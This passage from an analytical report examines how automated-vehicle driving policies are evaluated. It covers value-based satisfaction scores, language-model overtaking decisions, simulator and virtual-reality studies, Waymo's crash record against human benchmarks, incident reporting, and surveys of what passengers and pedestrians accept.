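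The team simulated a car that came up behind a slow cyclist, with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds. The car then broke a traffic rule by crossing into the other lane to pass the cyclist, and reached its goal after 18 seconds.

The trigger came slightly earlier than the published formula predicts. At 11.5 seconds, the formula still gives a score of 0.74, even if the car had been close to the cyclist from the start. Slightly different constants could explain this, and it hardly affects the result.

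The cyclist's score has a more obvious problem. It multiplies a term for safety by a term for comfort, which falls once the car has followed within 8 metres for more than 5 seconds. When the car is at a distance $d$ of less than 8 metres, the printed safety term is

$$R_{safety} = \frac{1}{e^{0.2(d-8)}}.$$

This equals 1 at 8 metres, 1.8 at 5 metres and 3.3 at 2 metres. The term exceeds the maximum score and implies that cyclists feel safer as a car gets closer. The sign is almost certainly a misprint. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, print the same term with $8-d$ in place of $d-8$, which gives 0.55 at 5 metres and 0.30 at 2 metres. The simulation results also fit the corrected version, because the cyclist's score fell as the car passed.

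Even with the sign corrected, the formulas give strange scores. The table shows the results for three situations, assuming lanes 3.5 metres wide and no loss of comfort from earlier close following.

| Situation | Policymaker | Cyclist | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m behind the cyclist for 12 s | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 13 m behind the cyclist for a minute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passing 3 m away in the middle of the oncoming lane, after 14 s within 12 m | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

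In the second row, the car achieves full satisfaction scores for everyone by dropping back a few metres. Its passenger is still late for the meeting, but the driver's score only measures time spent close to the cyclist, so the delay doesn't lower it. The supervisor is supposed to respond to the driver's interest in arriving quickly, yet it would let the car follow the cyclist at 13 metres for an hour. A score that compared the expected arrival time with the planned one would be closer to what the driver cares about.

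In the last row, the policymaker's score stays just above the threshold even though the car is in the middle of the oncoming lane. That score alone would not make the supervisor move the car, even if a lorry were approaching. The formula measures obedience to the marking but leaves out what makes crossing it dangerous, such as oncoming traffic and a short view ahead.

The method formally requires every score to stay at 0.7 or higher throughout. Under the corrected formula, the cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres. No car can leave that much room on an ordinary two-lane road, so the rule would forbid every overtaking manoeuvre, including the one in the simulation. In practice, a score below the threshold only triggers replanning.

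### Impatience as the trigger

The driver's impatience set off the alarm because of how the team designed the scores. Close following steadily lowers the driver's and cyclist's scores, but the policymaker's score never falls with time. A car that keeps obeying the law close behind a cyclist will therefore eventually trigger a new plan. The outcome might be different if the policymaker's score also fell with every second spent in the wrong lane, or with every crossing the fleet made that day.

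The team took its distances and waiting times from research on cyclists and drivers, but the exponential shape has weaker support. The paper defends it with research on how people misjudge small and large probabilities, which is little evidence of how quickly a driver loses patience. The shape matters little here, since doubling the constant 0.2 would bring the trigger forward to 10.9 seconds and halving it would delay it to 13.6. The 10-second allowance matters far more, and many people would consider a driver impatient for crossing a double line after 12 seconds behind a cyclist.

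The paper acknowledges that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values and leaves open how the planner should choose among the alternatives, but the planner must still choose somehow. It normally treats the oncoming lane much like an obstacle by assigning a very high penalty to entering it. When the trigger fires, the planner can lower that penalty. An engineer has therefore decided in advance that the car may break the law when someone is dissatisfied, and the scores only determine when. The planner could instead have raised the penalty for driving close behind the cyclist, and the car would have dropped back.

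*Assessing the Alignment* scores four possible paths. In three, the vehicle overtakes the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and in the fourth it stays behind. Each person's score is an average over the whole path, and a path's total score is a weighted sum of the three averages. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake came first and staying behind came last.

Few cyclists would choose the small gap, and it probably won partly because the model averages scores over each path. If a car frightens a cyclist enough to lower their score from 1 to 0.3 for 2 seconds of a 20-second path, the average is still 0.93. A car close behind the cyclist, however, keeps lowering the average for as long as it stays there. The wider paths also score lower with the policymaker because they use more of the other lane. Geisslinger's risk-based planner avoids the averaging problem by using each person's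 highest risk along a path instead.

Suryana and colleagues worry that an engineer could leave somebody out by giving them no weight. They therefore multiply each path's total by a balance factor, which is 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 when anyone has none. But the factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four totals by the same number and cannot change which path ranks first. If the cyclist's weight is 0.01, all four totals shrink, but the path that suits the other two still ranks first. The totals all become zero only when someone's weight is exactly zero. Requiring a weight of at least 0.2, say, for the cyclist would protect them more effectively. Suryana and colleagues leave open what the weights should be.

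### Giving the reasons to a language model

All these scores require somebody to turn a reason into a formula. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) instead gave AI models the reasons in words. The researchers showed the cyclist case to three models from the GPT-4.1 family, which can process images as well as text, and asked whether the car should pass. The car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds and the road was clear. Without a list of reasons, none of the models chose to pass in any run. With the 13 categories from the interviews, the largest model chose to pass in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also told to reason step by step. The smallest model chose to pass only when it had both the reasons and an instruction to reason, and then in only 8 to 11 runs.

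The decision changed when the reasons did, which looks like tracking, but the instructions that came with the list may also explain the change. They said to put physical harm first and to weigh everything else, including legality. This allowed a model that had treated the law as binding to trade it off against comfort and efficiency. The researchers also selected the model and the style of reasoning that best matched the experts' preferred answer, which partly explains the close agreement.

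Their further tests, in which another car was approaching, are more informative because they varied the facts of the scene. The model was much more likely to pass when the oncoming car was further away in time, as it should be. A vehicle waiting behind raised the odds of passing nearly fourfold. A passenger in a hurry more than halved the odds, which is odd, because a person's hurry may be a weak reason to pass but is hardly a reason to stay behind. The time already spent behind the cyclist made no clear difference.

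The length of the answer had one of the largest effects on the model's decision. In one comparison, the oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away and the model was instructed to compare both options before deciding. It overtook the cyclist in 93 per cent of runs when its answer had no length limit, and in none when the explanation had to fit in a few sentences. People do not decide whether to overtake a cyclist based on the length of an explanation, so a decision that depends on it fails the tracking condition. Newer models were already available and might be more consistent, but a developer would have to test this.

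Suryana and colleagues base their standard for a correct answer on the interviews, in which they say a clear majority of experts recommended overtaking. That majority appears to exist only among the experts who volunteered a recommendation. The experts are also a narrow group to rely on, because the tracking condition concerns the reasons of the people whom the car affects, and the researchers chose these 18 people for their work on automated vehicles. Some of them probably cycle, but they answered as professionals watching a video. Someone who cycles on that road every day might be more alarmed by a car overtaking across a double line than by one that stays 15 metres behind, or might be glad when the car passes.

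## How proposed policies are tested

Researchers can test a driving policy by asking cyclists how they feel about a car overtaking them, putting people in a simulator, running the software against recorded traffic, or counting crashes on real roads. A policy that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another, because each test leaves out some of the people affected or some of the policy's drawbacks.

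### Interviews and written scenarios

Expert interviews like those by Suryana and colleagues show which considerations a policy ought to cover, and researchers can hold them before anyone has built the software. A policy has a gap if the experts name something important that it can't represent. For example, a planner that only counts collisions can't account for a cyclist's stress. But interviews can't show how much that stress should count or how often the car would cause it.

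Written scenarios reach more people and let researchers change one detail at a time. For example, a researcher could ask 500 people to judge an overtaking manoeuvre as the car's passenger, and another 500 to judge it as the cyclist. If 80 per cent of the "passengers" approved but only 30 per cent of the "cyclists" did, that would count against the policy, even though 55 per cent approved overall. However, readers judge only a description, and the words "one metre of room" don't convey how different a pass at 80 km/h is from one at 30. If a small change in wording reverses the majority, the answers are poor evidence for any policy.

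### Simulators and virtual reality

In a driving simulator, researchers can record what people do as well as what they say, but many simulator studies involve no real driving software. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that the "automated" car usually follows a fixed script and doesn't react to the participant. In other studies, a hidden person drives the car. These studies show how people treat a car they believe is automated, but not how they cope with the way software drives.

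Scarì and colleagues tested one of the most influential "interaction-aware" controllers, which predict how a human driver would respond to each manoeuvre and take that into account when choosing one. The study that introduced the controller had only eight participants and mostly examined averaged paths and who gave way.

The new experiment had 20 participants in 10 pairs. They wore virtual-reality headsets and drove either on a one-lane highway or on the ramp joining it. Cruise control set each car's speed until the merging lane began, and then the participants took over. After 10 practice runs, each person drove 40 trials, half with their partner and half with the controller. The researchers told participants they would only meet each other, but gave the controller's cars different colours so that participants could describe those cars afterwards.

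The controller looked much like a human driver on the usual measures. Who went first differed only slightly, and the difference was statistically significant only when the participant was merging. The controller did worse on the other measures. Participants spent more time looking at its car, which the researchers took as a sign of mental effort. Using steering-wheel buttons, they also reported feeling safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and one said that a green car, driven by the software, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Five of the 13 responded by taking the initiative and seven by driving more cautiously.

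Scarì and colleagues conclude that the controller did not significantly increase the risk of collision. It had 11 collisions, while human drivers had three with each other. That difference could be chance, but with so few collisions the experiment could easily have missed a doubling of the risk, so the result is not evidence that the controller was as safe as a person. The researchers also excluded trials with collisions before analysing how safe people felt. Most of those trials involved the controller, so the real gap in perceived safety may be wider than the reported one.

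Other features of the study make the controller's results harder to interpret. The simulator had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads. Most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology. The researchers also had to retune the weights in the controller's reward function to suit the simulator, and different weights might have made the car drive more calmly. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this version of the controller than against the whole approach. The evidence would be stronger if the extra effort persisted after participants had spent weeks getting used to the car, which a single session cannot show.

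### Recorded traffic

Researchers can test a planner in thousands of situations by placing it in recordings of real traffic and replaying everyone else's movements. This lets them test two policies in exactly the same situation, which never happens on a road. However, the other road users cannot react, which is a limitation of the tests by Geisslinger and by Tolksdorf and colleagues.

Drivers in replayed traffic recordings do not react to the automated car. A driver behind will not brake when the car stops for a pedestrian, and an oncoming driver will not slow down when the car turns into a short gap. Tests with replayed traffic therefore provide little evidence about who would give way to whom, which is most of the difference between assertive and conservative driving.

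Some researchers replace recorded drivers, who can't react to the automated vehicle, with simulated drivers that can. Scarì and colleagues warn that the simple driver models in common use misrepresent how people behave. Simulations also can't collect people's reports of feeling intimidated.

Designers often score a planner in simulation on the same quantity that the planner minimises. A bad result, such as the one for Geisslinger's principle of priority for the worst off, is therefore usually more informative than a good one.

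### Reference drivers

Regulators need a pass mark, and the UN's "competent and careful" human driver is meant to supply one. In its simplest form, such a model has a reaction time $t$ and a braking limit $a$. If another car cuts in while travelling slower by $\Delta v$, the model driver avoids a collision when the gap is at least

$$g = \Delta v\, t + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose the model driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. To avoid hitting a car that cuts in while travelling 20 km/h slower, the model driver needs a gap of about 8.7 metres. An automated vehicle fails the test if it hits such a car cutting in 12 metres ahead, because the model driver would have avoided it. If the car cuts in 6 metres ahead, the model driver would crash too, so a collision does not count against the automated vehicle.

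This is a reasonable way to judge how a car handles emergencies that somebody else causes. It does not help with the blocked crosswalk or the left turn, because an assertive car and a conservative one can both pass. A car that overtakes every cyclist with half a metre to spare can also pass, as long as it never touches one. To test driving style the same way, a regulator would have to specify how much room a careful driver leaves and how long a considerate one waits, and people disagree about those numbers.

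Waymo uses a stricter reference driver, who is never impaired and is always watching the conflict. Nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo cannot turn this standard into a crash rate, but it can use simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

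### Waymo's crash record

Crash records from a working fleet avoid most of these problems because the cars, streets and other people are real. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta metropolitan areas. In September 2026, Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

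Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because counting a collision between two human drivers only once would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police.

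After correcting for unreported crashes, human drivers had an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Over 271.3 million miles, those rates give about 1,023 injury crashes for human drivers and 182 for Waymo, a difference of 841. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Crashes that set off an airbag need no such correction, and Waymo had 82 per cent fewer of them.

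The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently checked Waymo's crash record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. IIHS researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small.

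Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, says Waymo's claims are overstated and would not apply to other companies even if they were true. The IIHS result makes it hard to argue that the claims are overstated for injury crashes. Koopman is right that they do not apply to other companies. Nobody can currently calculate those companies' crash rates, because companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

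Waymo's breakdown by type of crash says more about driving style than the total does.

| Injury crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Sideways between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front-to-rear between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's table does not separate crashes in which its car rear-ended another vehicle from those in which its car was rear-ended. But the IIHS study found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

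Combining the two gives a rough estimate. Human drivers should be in front in about half of their front-to-rear crashes, so the 169 would split into about 85 in which they were hit from behind and 85 in which they hit the vehicle ahead. If Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often, they did so in about 8 crashes, which leaves about 80 in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Other drivers therefore seem to run into Waymos about as often as they run into each other. The two data sets cover different years and kinds of crash, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate. Still, it is evidence against the fear that cautious software leads to many more rear-end collisions.

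An automated vehicle's caution may contribute to some crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed recent crashes and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious, as when one stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Why the total does not settle the style

A low crash rate shows that Waymo's driving as a whole injures fewer people, but not whether a more assertive version would injure more people than a more conservative one. An event that happens once per 100 million miles should occur only 2.7 times in Waymo's entire record. If Waymo had driven half of those miles with one version and half with another that caused the event twice as often, the worse version would still have an equal or lower count about a third of the time by chance. Researchers would need roughly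 4.5 billion miles, about 17 times as many as Waymo has driven, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The most relevant real figure has the same problem. Waymo's cars have had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, which is too few to show which of several software versions treats pedestrians best. Collisions with children are rarer still. The crash near a school in Santa Monica was only the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

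Waymo says it pools data from all its software releases because of this lack of statistical power. The pooled record therefore includes both the deferential driving San Francisco was used to and the more assertive driving Bindley described in late 2025.

There are enough injury crashes of all kinds for a crude comparison. Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025, according to CNN (2026), so it drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026, after the change of style. Understanding AI reports an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes up to the end of 2025, the same as the figure six months later. If the reduction over the new miles had been only 75 per cent, the overall figure would have fallen to about 79 per cent. The assertive tuning therefore does not seem to have raised the injury rate much, although Waymo may have made other software improvements over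 the same months that could have hidden some added risk.

The record also leaves out harm to people the car never touches. Waymo excludes crashes that involve no contact with its own vehicle because police data on human drivers exclude them too. This keeps the comparison fair, but if a Waymo's lane change makes a cyclist swerve into a parked car, the total omits the cyclist's injury. It also omits pedestrians who jump back from the bumper and drivers who wait behind a stalled Waymo.

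The 82 per cent figure also excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed the encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. California's freeway ban followed those encounters, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### What CNN found

A CNN investigation published in June 2026 covers some of what the crash record omits. Reporters searched police reports, calls for service and records of city council meetings, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos became confused in everyday situations. Maxwell (2026) summarises the findings in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*. People in San Francisco reported close calls involving pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Officials in Austin said that Waymos had obstructed emergency crews, including during the response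 to a mass shooting.

Waymo replied that these incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides, which number more than half a million a week. Even 500 reported incidents in a year would come to about one in 52,000 rides, though the true rate would be higher because most people frightened by a car never phone the city. CNN notes that federal and state rules do not require Waymo to fully track near misses, and Maxwell reports that a bill requiring companies to report them failed in Arizona.

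CNN's count cannot show that Waymos behave worse than human drivers, who also frighten pedestrians and block ambulances, because nobody counts those incidents. Driverless cars also attract attention, so people may report behavior they would ignore from a human driver. The investigation does establish that the cars cause problems that crash statistics leave out. Bryant Walker Smith, a researcher on automated vehicles, told CNN that robotaxis are replacing one set of transport problems with another. The injury figures suggest that this understates their benefits, since a blocked street is a much smaller problem than a broken spine unless it delays an ambulance.

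Some of the new problems are also unlike any that human drivers cause. Waymo's cars request remote guidance when they meet a traffic light that isn't working. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) explains that during the San Francisco power cut, so many requests came in at once that they overwhelmed the operators, and the cars blocked traffic while they waited. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would have missed this, because the delay came from the whole fleet following the same cautious rule.

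Koopman expects people to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, by asking what a human driver would have done, and considers that comparison more valid than the overall statistics. Incidents are useful for judging driving style because they show what the car did and to whom. But this approach misses the 841 injury crashes that did not happen, and the videos people share are not a fair sample. Reviewers could get a fairer one by drawing encounters at random from the cars' own recordings instead of waiting for complaints.

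### Measuring who bears the cost

A better test of driving style would measure whether a change that benefits some road users burdens others. When Waymo retunes its software, its passengers' trips may get shorter because the planner has become more efficient, or because pedestrians now wait longer. A tester cannot distinguish the two from trip times alone, and so has to measure how the same encounters affect both passengers and pedestrians.

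| Measure | Cost moves from passengers to others | Cost moves from others to passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time by type of road user | Trips get shorter while people at the kerb wait longer | People at the kerb wait less while trips get longer |
| Passing distance | Cars pass cyclists sooner and closer | Cars leave more room and follow cyclists for longer |
| Hard braking | Drivers nearby brake hard more often | The automated car brakes hard more often, jolting its passengers |
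| Time between a pedestrian clearing the lane and the car moving through | Gets shorter | Gets longer |

The change would benefit everyone in the table's first row if it shortened both trips and waits at the kerb, but a company would struggle to defend it if it lengthened both.

Automated vehicles encounter waiting pedestrians far more often than they injure people. If pedestrians' waiting times typically vary by about 5 seconds around the average, a tester would need only about 400 crossings with each software version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-second difference in the average wait. If one in ten of Waymo's rides met a waiting pedestrian, the fleet would reach the total of 800 crossings in about three hours. Waymo's cars already carry the sensors to record most of the data needed.

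Testers need to define their measures carefully. Hard braking for a child who runs into the road is good driving, so testers have to separate it from braking that better planning would have avoided. Averages can also mislead. If a car passes most cyclists at 2 metres but one in fifty at only 60 centimetres, the average is still more than 1.9 metres, so testers learn more from the closest passes. Waiting times leave out pedestrians who give up and walk to the next crosswalk. A car that intimidates enough people into doing so could even appear to have shortened the wait.

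## What passengers accept

A driving policy can do well on all of these measures and still fail because nobody wants to ride in the car. Passenger acceptance means that people will buy a vehicle that follows the policy, ride in it and leave its automation switched on. Acceptability, by contrast, requires that the developer could justify the policy to everyone it affects, including people who never ride. Passing every cyclist with 60 centimetres to spare might please a robotaxi's passengers, who would arrive sooner and barely notice the gap, but nobody could justify it to the cyclists.

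Passengers may also refuse to ride in a vehicle even if they agree with the reasoning behind its driving policy. Suppose that a hard stop gives the passenger a one-in-1,000 chance of a sprain, and that killing a child is 1,000 times as bad as a sprain. A planner that minimised total risk would then brake hard whenever the chance of killing a child exceeded one in a million. On a street with parked cars, it would brake hard repeatedly, nearly always unnecessarily.

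Researchers can measure acceptance by asking people what they would do (stated preferences) or by observing what they choose (revealed preferences). Waymo provides about half a million rides a week, so many people accept its cars in practice. Some passengers fall asleep in them. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that the companies publish no figures, but that officials in Austin put the number of such incidents in San Francisco at 250 in 2025. Falling asleep is stronger evidence of trust than a questionnaire answer, although some of these passengers had presumably been drinking.

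Ride counts do not show that passengers approve of how the car treats pedestrians, because passengers also choose a ride for its price, wait and privacy. The counts also leave out people who disliked the driving style and stopped riding.

### The social dilemma surveys

The best-known evidence of a gap between what people approve of and what they would buy concerns unavoidable crashes. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015, paying each participant 25 cents. In most scenarios, a car could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

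| People | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative is riding with you? (1 to 100) | Median 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
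| 267 | Divide 100 points among several algorithms | The self-sacrificing car got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people and 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? (0 to 100) | Average agreement below 50 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median 59 without the law, 21 with it |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted to choose a car that protects its own passengers and leave the sacrifices to others. Governments often solve such problems with rules that apply to everyone, as they do with vaccination. But participants disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, and said it would put them off buying one. Such a law could therefore increase deaths by delaying the adoption of a safer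 technology.

If sales fell in proportion to the last pair of medians, each regulated car would have to prevent 2.8 times as many deaths as an unregulated one to save the same number of lives. But a rating of 21 out of 100 does not mean a 21 per cent chance of buying a car, and nobody could buy an automated car in 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that they had measured opinion at the very start of a public debate and that the gap might not last.

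Later surveys have found similar gaps elsewhere. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, expect a social dilemma in Japan too, and found that people there would pay less for automated driving than earlier estimates suggested Americans would. *Causes of Social Dilemma*, which compares the two countries, found that Japanese participants who usually rode with their families were unwilling to buy the car that minimises deaths. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that people in Britain and Japan became less willing to buy a driverless car if the law fixed its ethical setting. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, describe a study by Liu and Liu in which people would pay more for a car that protected its passengers.

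These are all stated preferences, so replicating the result does not show that anyone would act on it. A 2017 commentary, also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the scenarios gave participants only part of the relevant information and that the purchase questions did not fully measure willingness to buy. Some of these questions asked about *relative* willingness, which can show that a buyer prefers one car to another but not whether they would buy either.

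### From fatal crashes to lost seconds

The inference that people will also reject a car that is considerate in ordinary traffic depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

In the surveys, the passenger and the pedestrians have completely opposed interests. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, a more recent survey, creates the same conflict by having the brakes fail with five pedestrians ahead. When the brakes work, both usually want the car to brake early. Their interests still conflict at the blocked crosswalk and over how long to wait for someone standing at the kerb, but for much less of the trip.

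Passengers also have much less to lose in these everyday decisions. In the earlier example, slowing down for a blocked crosswalk added about 3.5 seconds, so doing it ten times would add 35 seconds, or about 4 per cent, to a 15-minute ride. Someone who refuses to buy a car that might kill them would not necessarily refuse a 35-second delay, and drivers already put up with speed limits that delay them more.

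Uncertainty, which Bonnefon and colleagues left out of their scenarios, may also change people's answers. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites research in which participants' preferences depended on whether they knew the odds. The participants also wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, even when another action would have done more good. In Krügel and Uhl's survey about unlikely collisions, people who imagined themselves in the automated car were more generous than people's answers about buying a car would suggest.

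In one respect, everyday driving style is more likely to affect sales than a car's willingness to sacrifice its owner, because every owner would learn within a week whether the car dawdled at junctions, while hardly any would ever learn from experience whether it would sacrifice them. However, passengers feel each delay but not the small risk it removed, and they may never see the cyclist whom a closer pass would have frightened.

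The temptation to free-ride probably carries over from fatal crashes to everyday driving. A person may want other people's cars to wait for them at the crosswalk and their own car to hurry. The temptation should be weaker than in a fatal crash, because the same person may be a passenger and a pedestrian on the same day, and can regain on foot the seconds lost in the car. This balance doesn't hold for people who never ride, who lose nothing by a considerate policy, or for people who rarely walk, who gain little from it. A survey could test for free-riding by describing one car that slows to 20 km/h at blocked crosswalks and another that passes at 35 km/h, then asking which car people would buy and which they want on their own street.

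### Whether riders want a car that drives as they do

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want an automated car to share their driving style. Fifteen students each drove a simulated route, then returned on another day to ride through parts of it as passengers. The car used four styles in random order: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and the student's own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky movements so that students would not recognise their own driving.

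The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which one that was. One student complained about a stretch of their own driving: "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have". A car that learned from its owner's habits could therefore drive too aggressively for them. They might be satisfied with a calmer car and believe that it drove as they did.

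The preference was clear when a slow car ahead forced a lane change in front of faster traffic and when the car turned left at a junction, but not in the other two tests. The participants were very few and young, and the simulator did not move, so they did not feel the braking. Basu and colleagues scored driving style by distances to other cars and speeds at junctions, so the study does not show how much room the students wanted the car to give pedestrians.

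Later evidence gives little support to the idea that matching the driving style to the passenger matters much. *Designing The Drive* (2025) summarises a simulator study in which people rated a standard automated style 4.6 for comfort and a personalised one 5, with no reliable difference between them. Science 2.0's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an older pilot that compared two styles using real vehicles in a warehouse laid out like a town centre. One style entered junctions without stopping whenever its sensors and data links found them clear, while the other stopped and edged forward as people do. The 43 participants trusted both about equally, and trusted both more with each of four rides. First impressions of an unfamiliar style may therefore be a poor guide to what regular riders will accept.

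A more assertive ride can still be less comfortable, partly because of the danger to somebody else. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced a real car's motion. The car took a bend and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a "dynamic" style, with or without a pedestrian crossing in front. Participants turned a knob to show their comfort from moment to moment.

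The pedestrian made no difference to participants' comfort in the calm driving style but doubled their discomfort in the dynamic one. Apart from the time spent standing still, the car moved identically with and without the pedestrian, so the extra discomfort came from seeing someone in front of a car that was stopping late, not from harder braking. Surprise may explain part of this, and so may the researchers' false warning, given before the last four runs, that the car might hit the pedestrian. Still, the result suggests that passengers care about more than arriving quickly.

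The knob showed that riders were uncomfortable, but nobody in the experiment used the red emergency stop button or mentioned wanting to. Of the 24 people whose faces the face-reading software could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event, and the software classified eight of the other nine as "happy". A company that relied on cabin cameras or stop requests would have wrongly concluded that these riders were content.

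### Judging the car from inside and outside

The role people are asked to imagine themselves in affects whom they choose to save. Mayer and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,390 people in Germany, randomly assigning each the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Participants saw sketches of a car that would kill either the people inside it or the people in front of it, and had 15 seconds to choose. Those in the pedestrian role were always the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger role were the least willing.

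Participants' choices differed by role, but in every role they became more likely to choose to save the larger group as more lives depended on the choice. A fifth experiment tested whether participants were only trying to look unselfish. It used a questioning method that hides each person's answer but lets researchers estimate the overall share, and the results gave no sign that wanting to look good had inflated people's willingness to sacrifice themselves.

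When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, most participants in Germany spared the pedestrian, except for those given the passenger's role in one experiment. Only 23 per cent of Bonnefon's US participants had approved of sparing the pedestrian. The surveys differ in country, year and wording, so they do not give a stable figure even for this simplest case. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which covers seven studies, found that prompting people to think as observers does not necessarily remove bias from their answers.

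In these experiments, each person took only one role and every scenario involved a death. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, had 32 people on a Spanish campus try both roles at an ordinary crosswalk. In each pair, one person rode in a real automated car while the other crossed in front of it, and then they swapped. A backup driver sat hidden behind the sun visor. The car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 or 20 metres before its stopping point. In some runs, a light strip outside and a screen inside showed what the car was doing.

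The table gives the answers from the runs without lights or screens. "Confident" covers the top two points on a seven-point scale.

| Answers out of 32 | As pedestrian | As passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when the car braked early | 15 | 21 |
| Confident when the car braked late | 10 | 8 |
| Called the early braking too cautious, at least somewhat | 18 | 12 |
| Called the late braking aggressive, at least somewhat | 11 | 24 |

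Both passengers and pedestrians had more confidence in a car that braked early. The same 32 people objected to late braking much more often as passengers than as pedestrians (24 to 11). Passengers feel the deceleration that pedestrians only see. The researchers compared the braking styles rather than the roles, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

Passengers were therefore more comfortable with the policy that also suited pedestrians, though it took about 2.4 seconds longer per stop. However, nobody in the study was running late, and the car always stopped in the test runs. The "aggressive" braking was also mild, at 1.7 metres per second squared, which is below the limit of 2 that Kapania and colleagues treated as comfortable. The study shows that passengers and pedestrians can agree about how a car should yield, but not that they agree about whether it should yield to someone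 who may be waiting for a friend rather than trying to cross.

The pedestrians' behavior did not always match their answers. When the car braked late, they reported feeling more confident with the light strip, but they did not step into the lane any sooner. A company that tested the light only with a questionnaire would have overestimated its effect.

Drivers of other cars also judge an automated car's style. In the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues, one participant found the software-driven cars indecisive, while another called them "aggressive, reckless" and the human-driven car normal. A car that changes speed abruptly can give both impressions, so a complaint about aggression does not always mean that the car leaves too little room.

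### Three views of Waymo's newer style

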